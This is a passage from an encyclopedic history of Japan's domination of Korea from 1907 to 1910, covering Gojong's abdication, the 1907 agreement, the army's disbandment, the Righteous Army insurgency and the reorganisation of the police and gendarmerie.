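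Yi Jun died at The Hague on 14 July. Accounts variously attribute his death to an illness, a hunger strike or an operation on a swelling on his face, and Katayama considers the cause unknown. In the best-known Korean version, he killed himself in front of the delegates. A North Korean stamp issued for the centenary shows him doing so in the conference hall, although the conference had never admitted him. The other two envoys left for London on 19 July.

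### The accusation and Tokyo's instructions

Itō heard on 2 July that the envoys had arrived. He asked Tokyo to find out whether Gojong had sent them, and already saw a chance to take control of Korea's taxes, courts or army. The next day he told Gojong in person that it would be better to declare war on Japan openly than to resist its protection by underhand means. On 6 July Itō had Yi Wan-yong tell Gojong that Gojong alone was responsible, that he had broken the 1905 treaty, and that Japan therefore had the right to declare war on Korea.

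Article II of the treaty gave this charge little support. In the Directory and Chronicle's translation, Korea had promised "not to negociate any Treaty or Agreement of a diplomatic nature" except through Japan, and the envoys had not negotiated anything. Article I, which gave Tokyo control of Korea's foreign relations, was a better basis for the charge, and Tsuzuki cited it when he considered summoning the envoys to explain themselves. Itō therefore had a reasonable case if the treaty was valid. But his accusation assumed that it was, and Gojong had been telling foreign governments for more than a year that it was not. A petition that no government had agreed to receive was also a very weak reason for war.

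On 7 July Itō asked Tokyo for instructions. He suggested a new treaty in which Korea would give up some of its internal powers. He also raised abdication, but insisted that Japan must not bear responsibility for it.

Ministers and genrō met on 10 July at the residence of Saionji Kinmochi, who had succeeded Katsura as prime minister. Three of the genrō, Matsukata, Inoue and Ōyama Iwao, wanted to take control of internal government and leave the emperor on his throne. Terauchi Masatake, the army minister, wanted Gojong to abdicate in favour of the crown prince. According to Han, he was alone in this. The group agreed to take control of internal government and left Gojong's fate to Itō. They sent the foreign minister, Hayashi Tadasu (not the Hayashi who had signed the 1905 treaty), to Seoul to explain the decision.

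The written instructions followed on 12 July. Their main plan had three proposals:

- the Resident-General would exercise the Korean emperor's powers over internal government
- Korea would settle important internal matters with the Resident-General and accept his guidance
- Japanese officials would become ministers of war and finance

A second plan added the abdication, which Tokyo would have preferred the Korean government to bring about itself. It also required the Resident-General's signature on Korean measures and put Japanese officials into the ministries as acting or deputy ministers.

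In Han's view, removing Gojong was not Tokyo's first aim, and angry newspapers at home changed the government's mind. The *Osaka Mainichi*, which had the story from Takaishi, called for an apology and an abdication. Ministers remembered the Tokyo riots over the 1905 peace terms. After the British, French and American ambassadors indicated they would not object to whatever Japan did, the government told Hayashi to settle matters quickly with Itō, bearing in mind the public's unexpectedly hard mood. Han reads this as an order to carry out the abdication, but the words he quotes do not include such an order, and the decision was already Itō's to make.

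The idea of removing Gojong predated the Hague mission. Katayama reports that Yi Wan-yong had suggested it in December 1906. Eo Dam says that, even earlier, Itō had sounded out another of Gojong's sons, Yi Gang, about taking the throne. Yi Gang reportedly refused after an adviser warned him that he had no following and would be betraying his father. Eo disliked Itō's administration, so his account calls for caution. But Yi Wan-yong's suggestion alone shows that the mission gave an opportunity to people who already wanted Gojong removed.

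### Regency or abdication

Yi visited Itō on 6 July and said that if the state and the people could be saved, there was no time to worry about the emperor's person. Itō took this as a hint at abdication. On 18 July a cable in the Gisborne Times' *Emperor Asked to Abdicate* (1907) reported that Yi had asked Gojong to give up the throne and suggested that he go to Tokyo to apologise, but that Gojong had given no definite answer.

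The United Press Association's *Korea and Japan*, a cable of 20 July, reported Itō's claim that he had refused to intervene even when Gojong asked him to, and that the cabinet had acted entirely on its own initiative. According to Itō, Gojong then consulted his elder statesmen, who unanimously agreed with the ministers. But another cable, in the Press Association's *Abdicated*, reported that the elder statesmen had themselves written to Itō. They promised to support Japan if it treated the emperor fairly, and warned that otherwise they and the whole nation would prepare to die as martyrs. Given that letter, they were probably not eager for Gojong to abdicate.

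Henry Cockburn, the British consul-general in Seoul, did not believe Itō either, because the cabinet could not have stayed in power without Japanese support. Katayama thinks Cockburn underrated the Korean politicians, arguing that Yi hoped to preserve a Korean state by cooperating with Japan and that Gojong was an obstacle to this. Katayama is probably right about Yi's motives, but that does not clear Itō. The ministers were pressing the emperor with a threat of war that Itō had supplied, and they were doing what Tokyo had hoped.

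Gojong gave way during the night of 18–19 July. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907) quoted his edict, in which he complained of "improper men" among his ministers and compared the danger to that of "a person crossing ice". The edict ends, in the Korean court annals, with Gojong ordering the crown prince to take charge of the great affairs of state by *daeri*, which means acting on another person's behalf. Earlier Korean kings had handed business to their heirs in this way and remained king. The annals' wording therefore describes a regency, and a chronicle of the period that Fujimura quotes also calls the event *daeri*.

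Japan and the cabinet treated it as an abdication. Sunjong, who was thirty-three, became emperor on 20 July, and the Meiji emperor sent his congratulations the next day. The court then gave Gojong the title of retired emperor, which would have made no sense if his son were only standing in for him. Cockburn reported that Itō wanted a wide attendance at the new emperor's formal accession, so that the powers would accept the change as lawful. Gojong stayed away from the ceremony, according to Frederick McKenzie, the *Daily Mail* correspondent.

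Gojong does not seem to have thought that he had given up his authority. The Spectator accused him of constantly interfering with his son's actions, as one would expect of a ruler who had appointed a deputy and found that he had been replaced. It also accused him of trying to have his former ministers murdered, but this was a rumour.

People at court also tried, or were accused of trying, to stop the change. The authorities arrested a former police chief, several courtiers and a group of army officers, including Eo Dam, for plotting to overthrow the cabinet. One of the officers, Im Jae-deok, had been on duty in the palace on the night of the 17th. According to the chronicle, the army minister told him to open the gates when seventy military police arrived. Im replied that the minister's word was not enough and that armed men could not enter without the emperor's order. A military court sentenced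 him to eighty strokes.

Itō also took charge of the next heir. Sunjong had no children, so his young half-brother Yi Un became crown prince. Yi Un went to Japan to study in December 1907. Fujimura calls the studies a pretext for holding him hostage.

### The riots in Seoul

Crowds had gathered around the palace before the abdication, and one crowd wrecked a newspaper office. On the afternoon of 19 July the protests became a riot. Korean soldiers fired on the Japanese and exchanged shots with Japanese police in the streets. Itō counted four Japanese policemen dead and more than thirty wounded that day. Cockburn reported heavier fighting the next afternoon, with ten police dead, and a crowd burned down Yi Wan-yong's house.

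The Japanese were badly prepared for this. According to The Spectator, General Hasegawa had only 2,300 soldiers to keep order, while the Korean troops had 90,000 rounds of ammunition. He ordered his men to blow up the Korean magazines if they could not hold them. Cockburn estimated that about 3,000 Korean soldiers were still in the city and that the Japanese were only gradually disarming them. On 25 July three Japanese warships at Incheon landed troops and sailors for Seoul, according to cables collected in *The Crisis in Korea*.

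Itō did not wait for them. He had settled the terms of a new agreement with Hayashi, and he put the agreement to the Korean cabinet while the city was still tense. According to the same cables, there was consternation at court and considerable opposition. Yi Wan-yong signed on 24 July. Gojong's removal five days earlier had left no one above the cabinet who was likely to refuse.

### The seven articles

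The 1907 agreement is very short. Its preamble, as given in "The World and Japan" Database, states the purpose as the "speedy development of the strength and resources of Corea" and the welfare of its people. The agreement has no time limit, whereas Gojong had obtained a sort of time limit in the 1905 treaty, which was to last until Korea had attained "national strength".

Article I of the 1907 agreement put the Korean government under the Resident-General's guidance in administrative reform. In February 1904 Korea had promised only to adopt Japan's advice. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *Korean Affairs* (1907), Itō told a reporter that Japan had formerly been an adviser but was now directing, and he denied that Japan was annexing the country.

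Article II went further, barring Korea from enacting "any laws, ordinances or regulations" or taking any important administrative measure without the Resident-General's prior assent. Korea had no parliament, so laws still came from the emperor on his ministers' advice, but Itō could now block any of them. The agreement did not define "important", so in practice he could also decide which administrative measures needed his assent.

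Article III separated the courts from ordinary administration. Koreans had also wanted this reform, because the same local officials often both governed a district and judged its lawsuits.

Under Article IV, Korea needed the Resident-General's consent to appoint or dismiss any high official. Itō had picked Yi Wan-yong as prime minister in May, before he had a treaty right to do so.

Article V obliged Korea to "appoint as Corea officials the Japanese subjects recommended by the Resident-General". The version published by MOFA Republic of Korea (1907), South Korea's foreign ministry, similarly requires Korea to appoint "such Japanese as recommended". Koreans could still hold any office, and they continued to head the ministries. Summaries often get this wrong. The Spectator told its readers that only people whom the Resident-General recommended could hold office, and others have written that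 the agreement reserved all high posts for Japanese. But the article set no limit on how many Japanese the Resident-General could recommend, or for which posts. Because he could also veto Korean candidates under Article IV, he could fill as much of the government with Japanese as he wished.

Article VI forbade Korea to employ any other foreigner without the agreement of the Resident-General, Itō. Gojong had often turned to American and European employees for help against Japan, and Itō could now stop the new emperor from hiring any.

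Article VII cancelled the clause in the August 1904 agreement that had given Korea a Japanese financial adviser. The official English text misdates that agreement to 1905, while the South Korean version has the right year. Japan no longer needed an adviser in the finance ministry because it was about to place officials there, so the cancellation was not a real concession.

Itō signed the 1907 agreement for Japan, although it enlarged his own powers. Yi Wan-yong signed for Korea. In 1905 he had tried to keep the Resident-General out of internal affairs, but the agreement he now signed extended the Resident-General's powers to them. His signature is dated in the eleventh year of Gwangmu, Gojong's reign, because Sunjong did not yet have a reign name.

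### The memorandum and the vice-ministers

Itō and Yi also agreed on a memorandum, which they did not publish. The seven articles named no posts and gave no numbers, but the memorandum did. It set out new courts and prisons with Japanese in many of the senior positions, and it provided for the army's disbandment except for one battalion to guard the palace. It also dismissed all the advisers who had worked in the Korean government since 1904 and listed the Japanese who would become Korean officials:

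- the vice-minister of every ministry
- the head of the interior ministry's police bureau
- the police commissioner and his deputy
- secretaries in the cabinet and in every ministry
- an administrator, a police chief and several clerks in every province

Further appointments in finance, policing and technical work were to follow under a later agreement. The published text showed that Japanese could join the Korean government, but not that they were about to take the second-highest post in every ministry.

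The table compares the result with what Tokyo had proposed twelve days earlier.

| Tokyo's proposals, 12 July | Outcome by 24 July |
|---|---|
| Resident-General exercises the emperor's powers over internal government | Not adopted in this form; he gained a veto over laws instead |
| Korea settles important matters with him and accepts his guidance | Articles I and II |
| Japanese ministers of war and finance | Not adopted; the ministers remained Korean |
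| Gojong abdicates in favour of the crown prince | Sunjong became emperor on 20 July |
| Resident-General signs Korean measures | Not adopted; he gave his assent beforehand |
| Japanese acting or deputy ministers | A Japanese vice-minister in every ministry |

Itō left out the proposals that the public would have noticed most. He would not sign Korean decrees, and no Japanese would head a ministry. The published articles stated openly who was in charge, and New Zealand's Evening Post, in *Far East* (1907), thought that the agreement ended Japanese pretence. But the new arrangement also depended on the government still appearing Korean.

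A vice-minister was in a much stronger position than an adviser. Megata, the financial adviser, had to be consulted, but he was outside the ministry's chain of command, and a Korean minister could delay or leave a paper unsigned. A vice-minister ranked directly below the minister, supervised the staff and controlled what reached the minister's desk. Arai Kentarō took this post in the finance ministry, Kuratomi Yūzaburō in justice and Tawara Magoichi in education.

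The Japanese vice-ministers were formally Korean officials, but Itō had chosen them. Under Article IV of the 1907 agreement, a Korean minister could not dismiss his deputy unless Itō agreed. A Japanese vice-minister could now propose a new school regulation, for example, and send it to Itō for assent, and the Korean minister and emperor would then issue it in their own names. Before July, Itō had needed to persuade the ministers in his council. He still met with them, but if a minister disagreed, his ministry could now go on working without him.

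Some of the resulting laws were sensible. On 15 August a decree in Sunjong's name forbade boys to marry before seventeen and girls before fifteen. Korean reformers had tried to end child marriage in 1894. But Koreans who objected to the decree could no longer appeal to anyone with the power to change it, because the emperor and his ministers could not repeal it without Itō's consent.

JACAR's *Korea-Japan Agreement* (1907) describes the Korean government after July as having only a "nominal existence". This is a fair description of who made decisions, though Japan still needed Korean ministers to sign agreements, and Yi Wan-yong could still bargain over his signature. Claude MacDonald, the British ambassador in Tokyo, wrote in August that Itō had become "the uncrowned King of Corea" and could now employ Japanese officials in large numbers, though Japanese red tape might give him trouble.

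In Japan, business leaders prepared a banquet to celebrate the agreement. The newspapers Katayama examined were divided over the agreement, but they all opposed celebrating it. The *Yorozu Chōhō* thought the terms too mild, while the *Miyako Shimbun* had opposed removing Gojong and warned against going on to annexation. Some papers opposed a celebration out of regard for Korean feelings, and others because they thought the difficult part was still to come. By the time Itō reached Tokyo on 20 August, he had already carried out the memorandum's clause on the army, and former Korean soldiers were fighting the Japanese in the provinces.

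## The army: disbandment in 1907 and the guerrilla war to 1910

Korea had perhaps 8,000 or 9,000 soldiers left in the summer of 1907, some 3,000 of them in Seoul and the rest in provincial towns. Some reference works give a total of 28,000 for that year, but this figure probably dates from before the cut that Japan imposed in April 1905. The provincial garrisons alone had numbered about 18,000 in 1901. The remaining soldiers had no chance of defeating Japan in the field, but they had rifles and sergeants who could drill recruits, and some of them had fired on the Japanese in the July riots.

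The memorandum of July 1907 kept only one battalion (*ichi daitai* in the Japanese text), to guard the palace. In a widely circulated English version, "the first battalion", which guarded the emperor, is disbanded instead. The translator seems to have read "one battalion" as "the first battalion" and dropped the verb "keep". Later events confirm the Japanese reading. A palace battalion still existed that November, when the Korea Garrison Army borrowed 250 of its men as scouts and interpreters, and a small guard unit remained at the old palaces until 1931.

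Under the memorandum, Korean officers would also train with the Japanese army, and Japan would set up courses for new officers. An edict in Sunjong's name stated that hired soldiers could not defend the country properly, and that Korea would train officers now and introduce conscription later. Korea never introduced conscription, so it had a plan to train officers but almost no soldiers for them to lead.

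### 1 August 1907

On the morning of 1 August General Hasegawa called the senior Korean officers to his residence to hear the disbandment order. They were to parade their men without weapons, pay them a gratuity and send them home, while the Japanese collected the rifles from the empty barracks. McKenzie's *The Tragedy of Korea* puts the parade on the next day, but Korean accounts usually put it later the same morning, which fits better with the speed of what followed.

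Major Pak Seung-hwan, who commanded the first battalion of the first guard regiment, went back to his barracks and killed himself. His men nearly killed their Japanese instructors, broke into the ammunition room and fired from the windows at every Japanese they saw. The fighting began at half past eight. Japanese infantry attacked the front of the barracks with a machine gun and sent another party round the back. A bayonet charge from the rear ended the defence at noon. About 70 Koreans died, and the Japanese took some 500 prisoners and lost a handful of men.

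According to McKenzie, the Japanese soldiers treated the Korean wounded well, and for a few days the Japanese spoke of Koreans with more respect. But that night, gangs from the Japanese quarter beat and stabbed men they took for rebels. When the Residency-General found out, it stopped the gangs and arrested some of their members.

The authorities disbanded the provincial garrisons over the following month, so the soldiers there had time to hear what had happened in Seoul. At Wonju, east of the capital, a senior sergeant named Min Geung-ho led several hundred soldiers into the mountains. His band became the best known in Gangwon province. The garrison on Ganghwa island formed another band under Ji Hong-yun, also a sergeant. In Jeolla, in the south-west, former soldiers escaped from places of exile to join the bands, according to a local history published by Suncheon City.

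Righteous Armies had already risen against the 1905 treaty. Min Jong-sik, a former official, seized the town of Hongju in May 1906, and the elderly scholar Choe Ik-hyeon led a rising in Jeolla that June. The Japanese army and gendarmes put both down quickly. The disbanded soldiers gave the movement men who knew how to fight, although many of those who joined them were farmers, labourers or hunters with no military training.

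### McKenzie in the burned villages

By September refugees were climbing over Seoul's city wall at night with stories of massacre. McKenzie did not believe them at first, because he had travelled with a Japanese army during the war with Russia and admired its discipline. The Residency-General refused him a passport for the interior, so he let people think he was leaving for Siberia and rode out before dawn with a servant, horses and grooms.

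From a pass above Icheon, south-east of Seoul, he saw one village after another in ashes. The first he entered had contained seventy or eighty houses. Its people told him that insurgents from the eastern hills had pulled down some telegraph poles, fought the Japanese nearby and withdrawn. The soldiers then burned the village and seven others because the inhabitants had not stopped the insurgents. They shot an old man who begged them to spare his house, and another man who ran in to save his family records.

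McKenzie estimated that the Japanese had destroyed nearly half the villages on his road as far as Chungju, and four-fifths of those on the main road from there to Jecheon. Jecheon had been a town of 2,000 to 3,000 people. Insurgents had attacked a small Japanese detachment there at night, and the Japanese army retook the town and burned it as an example to the countryside. Only the magistrate's office and a statue of the Buddha were left. Birds were eating the harvest, and McKenzie thought that 10,000 to 20,000 people from the district were hiding in the hills.

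He saw the ruins himself, but he heard about the killings and rapes from villagers, who also had good reason to deny feeding the insurgents. He weighed this evidence with some care, judging that rapes were few and the work of exceptional units, though fear of them had emptied whole towns. His route covered one of the worst districts in one month, so his proportions cannot be applied to the whole country. But a public notice from Hasegawa supports his account of the burning. It announced that villages to which offenders belonged would be "held collectively responsible and punished with rigour", so the burning was more than the work of a few undisciplined companies.

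McKenzie also thought the Japanese army's conduct was stupid, because it was turning quiet families who had wanted to be left alone into rebels. A close associate of Itō's had told McKenzie in Seoul that people in the eastern mountains had seen few Japanese soldiers and needed to learn how strong Japan was.

At Yanggeun, on his way back toward Seoul, he finally met the insurgents. The first six carried five different kinds of gun, and he thought all of them useless. One was a muzzle-loader fired with a smouldering cord, and another was a small sporting gun of the kind fathers gave to ten-year-old boys. Some members of a band he met the next day were between fourteen and sixteen. A local commander asked him to buy them weapons and offered him 5,000 or 10,000 dollars, or whatever sum he liked, but he refused. The bands had hardly any common organisation. In each place a rich man secretly gave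 money to one or two open rebels, who gathered followers. The commander had just returned from visiting his family and found that a subordinate had fought a battle against orders.

McKenzie collected two accounts of that battle. The insurgents said that 200 of them had faced 40 Japanese and killed four, and that two insurgents had died and three had been wounded. The villagers said that there were about 20 Japanese, one of whom had a flesh wound in the arm, and that five insurgents were hit. Three of the five got away, but the soldiers found the other two lying unarmed on the ground and bayoneted them to death.

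### The advance on Seoul

In the winter of 1907–08 several leaders tried to combine their bands into an army and take the capital. *List of Wars*, an online catalogue of conflicts, reports that Yi In-yeong massed 10,000 men and came within 12 kilometres of Seoul before a Japanese counter-attack drove him back. Its figure of two Japanese divisions opposing him is too high. Japan normally kept one division in Korea at this time, and had added an infantry brigade in July and a cavalry regiment in October.

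Korean histories generally describe a smaller operation. Only an advance party of about 300 men under Heo Wi, a former official, got that close in January 1908, and the main force did not arrive in time to support it. Yi then learned that his father had died and went home to mourn him, as Confucian duty required. He had also written to the foreign consulates in Seoul asking them to recognise his men as belligerents under international law, but no government did.

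The plan would probably have failed even if Yi had stayed. His men had few modern rifles and would have had to attack a city full of Japanese troops supported by a railway. By gathering in one place, the insurgents also lost their main advantage, that the Japanese could not find them. The leaders, mostly scholars, had not given a command to Shin Dol-seok, a commoner who is said to have led more than 3,000 men in the south-east. Afterwards the bands mostly fought separately again.

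### The war in figures

The Korea Garrison Army's own history of the campaign records how many clashes each Japanese-controlled force had with the insurgents. The totals begin in October 1907, so they leave out the first two months of fighting.

| Period | Garrison army | Gendarmerie | Korean police | Total clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1907 | 223 | 10 | 4 | 237 |
| 1908 | 1,016 | 375 | 60 | 1,451 |
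| 1909 | 291 | 575 | 32 | 898 |
| 1910 | 19 | 121 | 7 | 147 |

The war peaked in the spring of 1908, with 467 clashes between April and June. Japan sent two more infantry regiments that May. From the last quarter of the year the gendarmerie, which Japan was expanding rapidly, did more of the fighting than the army.

Most of the clashes were small. The historian Hong Yeong-gi, writing in the Suncheon history, takes from the same army record a total of more than 140,000 insurgents engaged in about five years, or around fifty per clash. This total counts a man again each time he fought, so the number of insurgents in the field was always far below 140,000. The clashes that Suncheon City lists in its area involved bands of seven to 150 men. On 17 May 1908 seventeen men cut down telegraph poles. On 11 June soldiers and police surprised forty men under Jo Gyu-ha and killed fourteen. In August seven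 men attacked policemen escorting captured insurgents.

Japanese counts of the insurgent dead are high. An official statement reproduced in Papers Past's *Korean Insurgents* (1908) counted 12,916 insurgents killed between July 1907 and August 1908, against 169 Japanese. Hong cites a police file that records 14,566 killed by November 1908. For the calendar year 1908, Lone quotes the historian Ōe Shinobu's figures of 11,562 killed and only 1,417 captured.

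These numbers are roughly consistent, but they all come from reports by the units that did the killing, so their agreement does not make them accurate. Officers had a reason to report success, and they decided who had been an insurgent. McKenzie heard in many places that soldiers had shot men merely suspected of helping the bands, and officers could easily have reported these men as dead rebels. Japanese officials called the insurgents *bōto*, or "rioters", and a colonel at Chungju told McKenzie that they were mere robbers. Shin Chang-u (2022), in *朝鮮「暴徒」像の形成* ("The Formation of the Image of Korean 'Rioters'"), instead treats the fighting as a colonial war and studies how local newspapers in Japan spread the official picture of it.

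In 1908 the Japanese reported killing eight insurgents for every one they captured. Battles normally leave more men wounded than dead, and the winning side captures many of the wounded. Poor weapons can explain why the Koreans lost so many more men than the Japanese, but not why so few of them were taken alive. McKenzie concluded that in very many fights the Japanese killed the wounded and those who surrendered, and he noticed that their reports often gave a number of dead without mentioning any wounded or prisoners. The official figures for the following year support his conclusion. In Seoul on 1 August 1907, by contrast, with foreign consuls nearby, Japanese troops had taken several hundred prisoners in one morning.

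The clash totals are probably a fair guide to when the war grew and shrank, but the death totals are much rougher. They make it likely that well over 10,000 people died, but an unknown number of those were villagers, and nobody counted the people who died of cold or hunger after the army burned their homes. The insurgents' own claims are no more reliable, as the battle near Yanggeun shows.

### The south-west and the campaign of 1909

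Jeolla became the centre of the war as resistance weakened elsewhere. According to Hong, a quarter of all clashes took place there in 1908 and 46.6 per cent in 1909, when Jeolla also accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the insurgents engaged.

The Japanese had tried force in South Jeolla as early as February 1908, when they split a regiment into fifteen detachments and sent them through the province. According to the Suncheon history, they killed about 750 insurgents, including the leader Gi Sam-yeon, and captured about 700. If these figures are right, this operation accounted for half of the prisoners taken nationwide that year, and the ratio of dead to captured elsewhere was even higher than eight to one.

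An amnesty did little in Jeolla. The Korean government had offered pardons to insurgents in December 1907, and 8,728 men across the country had accepted by the following October, many more than the Japanese captured in battle. But of the 5,129 who surrendered at police stations, only 65 did so in South Jeolla. In April 1909 two Japanese battalions hunted for An Gyu-hong, who led a band around Boseong and Suncheon, but failed to catch him.

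The army returned in September with a much larger operation, which lasted until late October. Troops closed off the region and moved toward the south-western coast while boat crews watched the islands. They searched the same villages repeatedly and questioned the men they found. The authorities also encouraged people to inform on the insurgents during the campaign, according to Cho Jae-gon's study of how the Korean government and the Residency-General suppressed them. The authorities caught An on 25 September. Between late August and late November, soldiers or police captured or killed six of the sixteen leaders the Suncheon history lists as active in the area.

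As a result, clashes across the country fell from 343 in the second quarter of 1909 to 213 in the third, 92 in the fourth and 55 in the first quarter of 1910. Resistance also faded farther north, in the north-west of South Chungcheong province, where Kim Sang-gi (2025) counts 120 clashes in *The Righteous Army War and Imperial Japanese Oppression*. The bands there lost many of their leaders after October 1909 and broke into small groups. The area had too few mountains for them to hide in for long, and by early 1910 the fighting was nearly over. Some survivors crossed into Manchuria or the Russian Far East. An Jung-geun, who killed Itō in October 1909, had already led men into Korea from the Russian side in the summer of 1908 and been defeated.

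### Why the insurgents lost

The insurgents had no regular source of weapons. Korea's neighbours would not arm them, and Japan ran the railways and telegraphs and watched the ports. The bands could cut a line or ambush a patrol, but they could not replace the ammunition they used. No authority could make them cooperate, either. In April 1908 An Gyu-hong and others killed Gang Yong-eon, another leader in the same district.

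Courage and popular sympathy made up for some of this. When McKenzie asked a young officer whether he had posted guards for the night, the officer said that every Korean around was watching for the Japanese. Over time the Japanese acquired their own network, which Cho describes as made up of police agents, paid spies, village heads and Korean auxiliaries attached to the gendarmerie. The auxiliaries were not very reliable, and a great many deserted, but they knew the language and the hills. The insurgents killed Koreans who worked with Japan, which frightened some informers but made enemies of other people. Villagers could expect punishment from either side.

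The Korean state also fought the insurgents. Its government ordered their suppression by edict, passed heavy sentences on prisoners, put prices on leaders' heads and punished villages that helped the insurgents. In his notice of 1907, Hasegawa described his task as one given to him by the emperor of Korea. The insurgents said they were fighting for that emperor, but he could no longer issue an edict in their favour without Itō's consent.

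### The war and annexation

Itō had hoped to control the countryside gradually through a reformed Korean administration. The insurgency nearly stopped that work. He admitted that he could not merge counties or make other large changes to local government until the disturbances ended. Koreans increasingly refused to serve as county magistrates, and an attempt to form village self-defence groups had collapsed by the end of 1908. By then Itō had spent months in Japan and had told Hasegawa that he meant to resign.

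The guerrilla war delayed annexation, since Japan could not easily absorb provinces it did not yet control. Sone Arasuke, who succeeded Itō in June 1909, feared more unrest and wanted to wait. But the war also weakened the argument for waiting, because Itō's indirect rule was supposed to be cheap and need little force. After two years of fighting, soldiers who had always wanted direct rule could point out that Japan was already paying for a military occupation.

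The cabinet in Tokyo adopted a policy of annexation in July 1909, during a quarter with more than 200 clashes, but left the date open. The insurgency therefore probably hastened the decision but delayed its execution. It is harder to say how long the insurgency delayed annexation, because Japan was also waiting for the other powers. When Japan announced the annexation in August 1910, it told foreign governments that the existing system had not been able to keep public order, although its forces recorded only 24 clashes in all of Korea that quarter.

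## Police, courts and prisons, 1905 to 1910

The gendarmerie, which did most of the fighting against the insurgents from late 1908, was one of three police forces in Korea. The Korean civil police, which dated from the reforms of 1894–95, had a headquarters in Seoul and officers under the provincial governors. Japan's consular police had worked in the open ports since 1880, protecting and controlling Japanese residents, and had about 120 or 130 men before the war with Russia. The gendarmes came in 1896 to guard the Japanese telegraph line between Seoul and Busan. An agreement with Russia that year limited them to 200 men, but Japan soon kept slightly more.

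During the Russo-Japanese War, Japanese gendarmes enforced the army's martial law and took over much of the Korean police's work, although no agreement gave Japan that power. Japan took over Korea's courts and prisons in November 1909, and by the summer of 1910 it had put all police work in Korea under the gendarmerie's commander.

### Maruyama Shigetoshi's contract

According to the Japanese police's own account, the Korean government first raised the idea of a police adviser. Its ministers were alarmed that Japanese gendarmes were doing all the police work, and asked Hayashi Gonsuke, Japan's minister in Seoul, about hiring a Japanese expert to strengthen the Korean force. But on 20 December 1904 Hayashi told Tokyo that an adviser would be an effective way to take over the Korean police gradually. He wanted an adviser at the headquarters in Seoul, and a Japanese supervisor with several officers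 in each of the thirteen provincial governors' offices.

Maruyama Shigetoshi, a section chief in the Tokyo police, took the post in February 1905. His contract required the Korean government to obtain his consent before it carried out any police business.

Korean officials soon found ways around Maruyama. In March the government created a police bureau inside the interior ministry and gave it control of the provincial police, so the headquarters Maruyama advised controlled only Seoul. Sin Tae-hyu, the national police commissioner, resigned that summer but kept sending orders to the station chiefs from his house. Maruyama's office did not move into the interior ministry until October 1906, so the reorganisation hampered him for a year and a half.

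Maruyama's Japanese colleagues also hampered him. Megata Tanetarō, the financial adviser, wanted to reform the finances first, while Maruyama thought that tax collection should be built around a working police force. They settled on about 50 police officers for each province, although Maruyama's staff had wanted 130. The Korea Garrison Army wanted any new Japanese policemen to take orders from its local commanders, but the foreign minister refused. In November 1905 General Hasegawa, the garrison commander, recommended that the gendarmerie alone exercise all police powers for a transitional period.

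### Itō and the Korean police

When Itō Hirobumi became Resident-General, he rejected Hasegawa's advice. At his first council with the Korean ministers, on 13 March 1906, he said that Japanese troops would have to stay but that he wanted to use them mainly for defence. The police, strengthened by Japanese officers, would keep order. Itō was worried about foreign opinion and had warned the garrison that every government with a representative in Korea would be watching how the troops behaved.

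Resident-General Itō Hirobumi cut the gendarmerie's posts from 56 to 32 and removed the death penalty from the army's regulations. In June 1906 he took command of the police advisers, who had until then answered to their employers in Japan. The Korean police added about 1,200 Japanese and more than 1,000 Koreans in two expansions, in June 1906 and July 1907.

| Force | 1904 | 1905 | 1906 | 1907 | 1908 | 1909 |
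|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean police: Japanese officers | – | 109 | 667 | 1,513 | 1,656 | 2,016 |
| Korean police: Korean officers | 2,250 | 1,728 | 2,737 | 2,242 | 2,731 | 3,299 |
| Gendarmerie: Japanese | 311 | 318 | 284 | 797 | 2,398 | 2,431 |
| Gendarmerie: Korean auxiliaries | – | – | – | – | 4,234 | 4,392 |
| Japanese consular police | 254 | 268 | 499 | – | – | – |

Japanese officers made up about 6 per cent of the Korean police in 1905 and 40 per cent in 1907. Koreans were always the majority, but their numbers did not reflect their influence. In the summer of 1906, the *Daehan Maeil Sinbo* complained that the force was choosing new Korean supervisors for their knowledge of Japanese and discharging experienced men.

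In the provinces, Itō mainly targeted the county magistrates, who served as police, judges and tax collectors. Many magistrates used these powers to extort money, so Korean reformers also had reason to want them curbed. A tax ordinance of September 1906 transferred tax collection from the magistrates to separate revenue officers, and the police advisers' men guarded the money. Governors had to handle lawsuits together with the advisers' local representative. In April 1906 the justice minister, Yi Ha-yeong, reported complaints to Itō's council that Japanese police were interfering in governors' trials and causing unfair judgments. Itō went further in June 1907 and ordered governors and magistrates to leave criminal investigations to the police.

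In January 1907 Itō told the Japanese staff whom the Korean government had hired for its courts to take real control of judicial business, even if judgments still had to go out in the governors' names. He said finance and the police would operate the same way, with Japanese doing the work and Korean names on the documents. Japan gained authority over Korean courts only six months later, under the 1907 agreement.

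That agreement ended the advisory system. According to JACAR, Japanese officers then controlled the Korean police directly. Maruyama became head of the Seoul police in August, and about 1,300 of his former staff joined the Korean service in November. Matsui Shigeru, until then Japan's Resident in Busan, took over the interior ministry's police bureau. From January 1908 he could give orders to the provincial police without going through the Korean governors.

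The former consular police joined the same force. A protocol of 29 October 1907 allowed officers of the Korean police to deal with Japanese residents, but only under the direction of Japanese authorities, so Korea gained no power over the settlers. The merger also saved the Residency-General more than 400,000 yen, which Japan spent on the gendarmerie.

### Akashi Motojirō and the gendarmerie

Itō had reduced the gendarmerie because he thought the police could keep order. The police could not contain the insurgency of 1907, and small parties of gendarmes were better than regular troops at pursuing guerrillas. In October 1907 Major-General Akashi Motojirō took command of the gendarmerie in Korea, and a Japanese imperial ordinance made public order its main duty. Akashi told Matsui that the Korean police would naturally have to obey him, since Japan was protecting Korea. Matsui doubted that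 a Japanese ordinance could legally place the Korean police under Akashi's command.

In May 1908 Itō, the army and the police agreed to recruit large numbers of Koreans. Akashi, who had seen the French use local soldiers in Indochina, wanted about 4,000. Matsui wanted to put them in the civil police. Akashi thought so many Koreans would be dangerous without enough Japanese to watch them, and Itō agreed that the gendarmerie could supervise them more cheaply. The Korean government paid for the auxiliaries, some of whom Akashi expected to recruit from the Korean army that Japan had just disbanded.

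The gendarmerie grew from 797 men in 1907 to 6,632 in 1908 and became larger than the civil police. Nearly two-thirds of the expanded gendarmerie was Korean, and Japan could not have covered the country so quickly with only its own men. The number of gendarmerie posts rose from just over 200 to 453 between June and August 1908.

Itō tried to keep the duties of the gendarmerie and the police separate. An agreement of July 1908 made the gendarmerie responsible for offences against the state, the recruitment of rebels and robber bands. The police were to handle other crimes, but gendarmes could command them when the gendarmes' own duties required it. Matsui, whom the negotiators had left out, protested to Itō about this clause. Akashi was also unhappy, because he wanted the right to command the police whenever unity required it.

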